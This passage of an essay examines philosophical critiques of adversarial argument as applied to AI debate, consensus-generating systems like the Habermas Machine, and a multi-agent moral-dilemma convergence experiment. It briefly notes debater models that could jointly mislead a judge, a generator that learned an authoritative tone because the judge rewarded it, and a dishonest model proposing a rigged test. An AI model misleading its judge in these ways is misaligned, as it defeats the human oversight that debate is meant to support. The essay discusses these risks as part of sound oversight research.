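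Govier now admits that her original argument was flawed. She had inferred from "I hold X" that "those who hold not-X are wrong", and from there that "they are my opponents". But a critic whose objections improve an account is more like an aide than an opponent, and someone exploring how a claim might be supported may not hold it. Catherine Hundleby goes further in *Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries* (2013), denying that reasoning demands opposition. She also doubts that politeness can remove hostility, because standards of politeness differ for men and women. Govier accepts the point about politeness but still thinks supporting a conclusion involves minimal adversariality.

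Catarina Dutilh Novaes defends adversarial exchange as part of a cooperative enterprise. When two mathematicians check a proof, they share a goal, and one of them helps by trying hard to find flaws. She thinks how adversarial an exchange should be depends on how much conflict already exists between the parties.

Copies of the same model may bring very little conflict to a debate. In adversarial debate, the trainer creates conflict between the models through the reward, because they may be in conflict with the judge and could mislead the judge together. If the trainer has no such worry, Dutilh Novaes's standard gives little reason to set the models against each other.

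A speaker can also take the opposing side without wanting to win. Stevens and Cohen discuss the devil's advocate, a cooperative arguer who plays the opponent for the sake of the argument, in *Angelic devil's advocates and the forms of adversariality* (2021). ColMAD's prompt similarly tells each model to defend its answer and help the judge find the truth. A debater with a zero-sum reward plays the same part but has no stake in what the judge learns. Stevens and Cohen observe in *The attraction of the ideal has no traction on the real* (2018) that people would probably always argue cooperatively if circumstances were simple and they cared only about improving their understanding. People usually have other goals too, and so does a model trained to win.

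### Which criticisms reach AI debate

Some of Moulton's criticisms do not apply to AI debate. She points out that losing in public is a poor reason to give up a belief, since the loser can blame a bad performance. Socrates, in her reading, instead looked for premises the other person already accepted and tried to get that person to reconsider. In AI debate, neither model has to convince the other, because the judge decides. The debaters may also give positive reasons for their answers, and the judge compares two cases instead of testing one claim against counterexamples.

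Her concern that an aggressive style puts women in philosophy at a disadvantage doesn't apply directly to language models. But she also argues that people mistake aggression for competence, and judges can make the same mistake about a model. In DeepMind's training study, the generator learned to write in an authoritative tone because the judge rewarded it.

The criticism of counterexamples applies more strongly to moral questions. Following a single branch of an argument can expose a false answer if the branch ends in a statement the judge can check, but moral questions often lack such a statement. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) gives the example of a small city deciding whether to close two blocks of a downtown street to cars. Both debaters might agree that pedestrians would gain space, that deliveries would move to side streets and that some disabled visitors would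 lose access to the kerb, but still disagree about how much each of these matters. The judge would then learn about one consideration by following one branch, but not how to weigh it against the others. Each debater would do best to steer towards whatever the judge already feels strongly about.

Rewarding debaters for winning may also favour vague answers if they choose their own, because an answer like "close the street if the community's needs are met" is hard to refute. Assigning the answers in advance prevents this, but if the best plan is to close the street only at weekends, a judge choosing between "yes" and "no" can't pick it.

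Moulton's objection to a paradigm would apply if developers trained a model on moral questions only through debate. The model would then learn to give whatever answers survive attack in front of one kind of judge. She would have much less reason to object to a debate over a single factual claim, such as whether shops on similar streets lost customers.

### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

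Seeking consensus avoids the fixed sides of debate, but it also has critics, several of whom use Habermas's work to argue against the Habermas Machine. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. An agreement therefore gets its authority from the reasons people give and accept in reaching it. If five people endorse a paragraph because it is pleasantly worded, their agreement lacks that authority.

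Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* uses this theory to question what kind of agreement the Habermas Machine produces, how morally inclusive that agreement is, and whether it is rational. Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the idea of a consensus generator. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) summarises Volpe's argument as a possible conflict between optimising for consensus and people's autonomy in communicating with each other.

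Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's designers misread Habermas. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". He still wanted people to be open to agreement when they enter a discussion, because someone who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically. But people who are open to agreement can still end up disagreeing, and any decision that follows stays open to challenge.

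The trials give this objection some support. Participants' views converged when they worked from a group statement, but not when they only read each other's opinions, even though the opinions contained the reasons. This isn't conclusive, because the opinions-only groups wrote no critiques, and a group statement can present reasons more clearly than a hurriedly written opinion.

### Values inside the aggregation

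Palomo Hernández also examines efficiency, fairness and scalability, three values that the designers use to judge the process. Each favours a particular idea of democracy, although it sounds neutral. Efficiency means saving time and money, partly by having the machine cut out stages of deliberation. Fairness means combining everybody's preferences by a formula. Scalability means adding more individuals, with no place for parties, unions or other groups that connect a small meeting to the wider public.

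Palomo Hernández objects that the formula is utilitarian. That description fits the averaging in the 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine's ranked voting, so the objection is partly out of date. But the deeper complaint applies to both systems, because both take people's preferences as given and look for the text that fits them best. In a deliberation, people are also supposed to ask what their preferences ought to be, which a voting rule cannot do for them.

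The researchers also decided what people could discuss. A language model wrote candidate questions from a list of examples, and the researchers removed any they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. Palomo Hernández sees this as a limit on what counts as political, but concedes that the tool would work just as well with questions the participants chose.

A further criticism is that the process cannot end in a finding that two positions are irreconcilable. The election always returns a winning statement, even if every member dislikes all the candidates. Researchers would see the problem in the low ratings, but someone who read only the statement would not. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra warns of a "consensus machine" that finds a compromise in wording without resolving the underlying tension. He notes that theorists of deliberation have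 moved from rational consensus towards pluralism and conflict, and that the trials didn't measure whether people came to respect those they disagreed with.

Lasting dissent is worth recording partly because the majority may be wrong. If the new pedestrian street turns out to isolate disabled residents, the council can use the record of their objection to see what to fix and whom to ask. The record is also useful if the majority is right, because a council told only that "residents support the plan" may not realize it will have to deal with shopkeepers who think the plan will ruin them.

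### DeepMind's answer

Tessler and colleagues respond to such concerns in their 2026 paper by distinguishing common ground from consensus. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. It can be a statement such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives the members an agenda for their next meeting. They also mention "meta-consensus", in which people who dislike an outcome accept it as legitimate because the process was fair. They describe the machine's statements as non-binding proposals for people to criticise, revise or reject.

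They also defend keeping participants apart, because people who write in private feel less pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the original trials, participants said they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and often learned about other viewpoints.

This answers the claim that such a system must hide disagreement, since a language model can describe a disagreement as easily as an agreement. It is less convincing about the system Tessler and colleagues tested, which wrote statements of shared belief in the first person plural. A statement such as "we could not agree about the shops" would have to beat smoother ones in the simulated election. Members might prefer it for its honesty, but the trials didn't set out to compare the two kinds of statement. The researchers themselves warn that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might produce short,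 bland statements.

### From 6% to 95%

If agreement gets its authority from people's reasons, agreement among language models has a further problem. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on and revising their own norms. Someone who rejects that argument might still hope that an answer to a moral dilemma is better when models with different roles agree on it than when they dispute it. An experiment by Cooper and Velásquez shows how much such agreement can depend on the procedure.

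Each dilemma had three roles: the person who has to decide, the person most affected and a third party. One dilemma involved a whistleblower at a drug company, and another involved an engineer of self-driving cars. For each role, a model wrote a statement that named the people with a stake, traced the consequences of each option and listed what was uncertain. The three agents then argued under four versions of the protocol.

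| Protocol | What the agents could do at the end | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with a fixed list | Choose one of the listed actions | 6% |
| Open debate | Propose any action, while a moderator model drafted a synthesis | 9% |
| Synthesis shown to the agents | Accept it, accept it with changes, or reject it | 0% |
| Synthesis revised to meet the requested changes | Accept or reject | 95% |

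In the third version, no agent rejected the synthesis, but each wanted a different change, so none of the debates ended in full agreement. In the fourth, the moderator wrote the requested changes into a new proposal and the agents voted on it, with 242 of 246 votes (98.4%) in favour. Full agreement requires three votes in favour, so this acceptance rate would produce full agreement in about 95% of debates (0.984³) if the votes were independent.

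Acceptance may show only that the proposal changed, though Cooper and Velásquez write that it shows the agents revising their positions. A shopkeeper who says "I'll accept the plan if you keep a delivery bay" and then accepts a plan with a delivery bay hasn't revised their position.

The last step also removed the option to accept with changes, so an agent that still wanted a change had to approve the whole proposal or reject it. The jump from 0% to 95% therefore reflects both a better proposal and the loss of that option, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Offering all three options for the revised proposal would have separated the two effects.

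The 95% also leaves out 18 of the 100 debates that Cooper and Velásquez planned. The other 82 produced a synthesis and reached the final vote, and 78 of those ended in full agreement. In a second test, with 30 everyday dilemmas and two models, they report 100% "combined convergence". But only 57 of the 60 debates reached full agreement, 22 of them early and 35 in the vote. The remaining three seem to count as convergence without being unanimous.

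All four rejections in the main test came from GPT-5.4-nano, while debates with GPT-4o on the same five dilemmas always ended in full agreement. Cooper and Velásquez interpret the rejections as positions that no compromise could accommodate, but how readily a model agrees probably mattered at least as much as the moral conflict. The choice of moderator mattered less, since replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no clear difference.

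### How much agreement should count

Agreement is evidence of a better answer only if good proposals win it more often than bad ones. Suppose a proposal is as likely to be good as bad, and the agents unanimously accept 95% of the good ones. Their agreement then raises the chance that a proposal is good from 50% to 51% if they also accept 90% of the bad ones, but to 83% if they accept only 20% of them. Cooper and Velásquez report an overall acceptance rate of 95% but don't test how the agents would vote on a bad proposal, so their result fits either case.

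Researchers could test this without settling which moral theory is right. The moderator could write a proposal that ignores one agent's request or plainly harms one of the parties, and the agents could vote on it without knowing that the flaw was deliberate. Tessler and colleagues ran a similar check on people in their experiment with withheld critiques.

The initial disagreement is suspect too. Cooper and Velásquez built the dilemmas to put the parties in conflict, and they gave the agents conflicting roles and, in the first version, a fixed list of actions, so the 6% rate of agreement is weak evidence of how hard the moral questions are. The protocol changed between the first and last rows of the table, so neither row proves how deep the conflict was, though a supporter of debate could cite the first to argue that it was deep and a supporter of consensus could cite the last to argue that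 it was shallow.

Cooper and Velásquez write in their ethics statement that "procedural multistakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent". A model that plays a disabled resident can't consent on behalf of real disabled residents.

### Outputs that keep the disagreement

One alternative to declaring a winner or seeking a shared statement on a moral question is to map the cruxes. For the street closure, two models, or two groups of residents, would list the claims on which their conclusions depend and mark which are about facts and which are about values. "Shops will lose customers" is a factual claim, while "Access for disabled visitors matters more than extra space for everyone else" is a value judgment, which the map would identify but leave to the council to make and defend.

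A map of a disagreement is most useful when the disagreement depends on a few claims. If each side is weighing a dozen considerations, Lewis's objection to double crux applies, and no single consideration would change anyone's mind. The map would then have to show how much weight each side gives to each one. A map can also leave out an affected party. On this problem, Cooper and Velásquez's tests of models working alone are more useful than the consensus experiment. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, four models named at most one affected party in 15% to 31% of their answers to everyday dilemmas, and expressed no uncertainty in 50% to 72%. A prompt that asked for the affected parties, consequences and unknowns in turn reduced these rates to at most 1.2% and 24.5%. A longer ordinary prompt that asked for every relevant perspective reduced them to at most 3% and 14%, so simply asking for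 them produced much of the benefit.

Another alternative is a majority and minority report, like a court's judgment with a dissent. The majority states its conclusion, and the minority writes its own section, which the majority can't edit. This prevents reversals like the one in the speed-limit statement. It suits a decision that somebody has to make now and may need to revisit. But a reader may count the signatures and skip the dissent, and a group with six positions would produce a very long document.

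Zaghouani proposes that each candidate statement the machine writes should include at least one minority criticism and a line naming an unresolved conflict of values. A program would also penalise "erasure", which it would estimate by comparing each important objection with the closest clause in the statement. If their similarity is 0.3 out of 1, the penalty is 0.7 multiplied by the importance of the objection.

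Suppose a smooth statement has a predicted endorsement of 0.90 and an erasure penalty of 0.7, while a franker one has a predicted endorsement of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.1. The smooth statement wins on endorsement alone. If the penalty counts half as much as endorsement, the franker statement wins, scoring 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 against 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Palomo Hernández complains about designers hiding values like this weighting in a formula, so Zaghouani suggests that participants' representatives and facilitators agree on a range for such weights before the deliberation begins.

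The penalty has a weakness, because a clause that dismisses an objection may be very similar to it. Zaghouani therefore also proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and leaving the final decision to people, who could veto the text. The design is an untested proposal.

When a disagreement is about facts, the two sides can design a test together. Scientists call this adversarial collaboration, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was a prominent advocate of it. The researchers agree on a study, write down beforehand what each of them expects and which results would count against their view, and publish the outcome jointly, often with a neutral colleague to settle disputes. The shopkeepers and the pedestrians' group could agree to close the street for three months. The shopkeepers might accept that steady sales would count against their fears, and the pedestrians'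 group might accept that a drop in sales of more than 10% would count against the plan.

Two AI models could draft such a test for a judge who can't follow their arguments. The judge would only have to check that the models had committed to different predictions, then wait for the result. The models would still be opponents, but they would have to cooperate on designing a test that could prove either of them wrong. A dishonest model might propose a test that it knows will favour it whatever the truth is, so the judge would need the other model to check for that. The council also couldn't learn from a trial closure, however well designed, how much a disabled visitor's access is worth.
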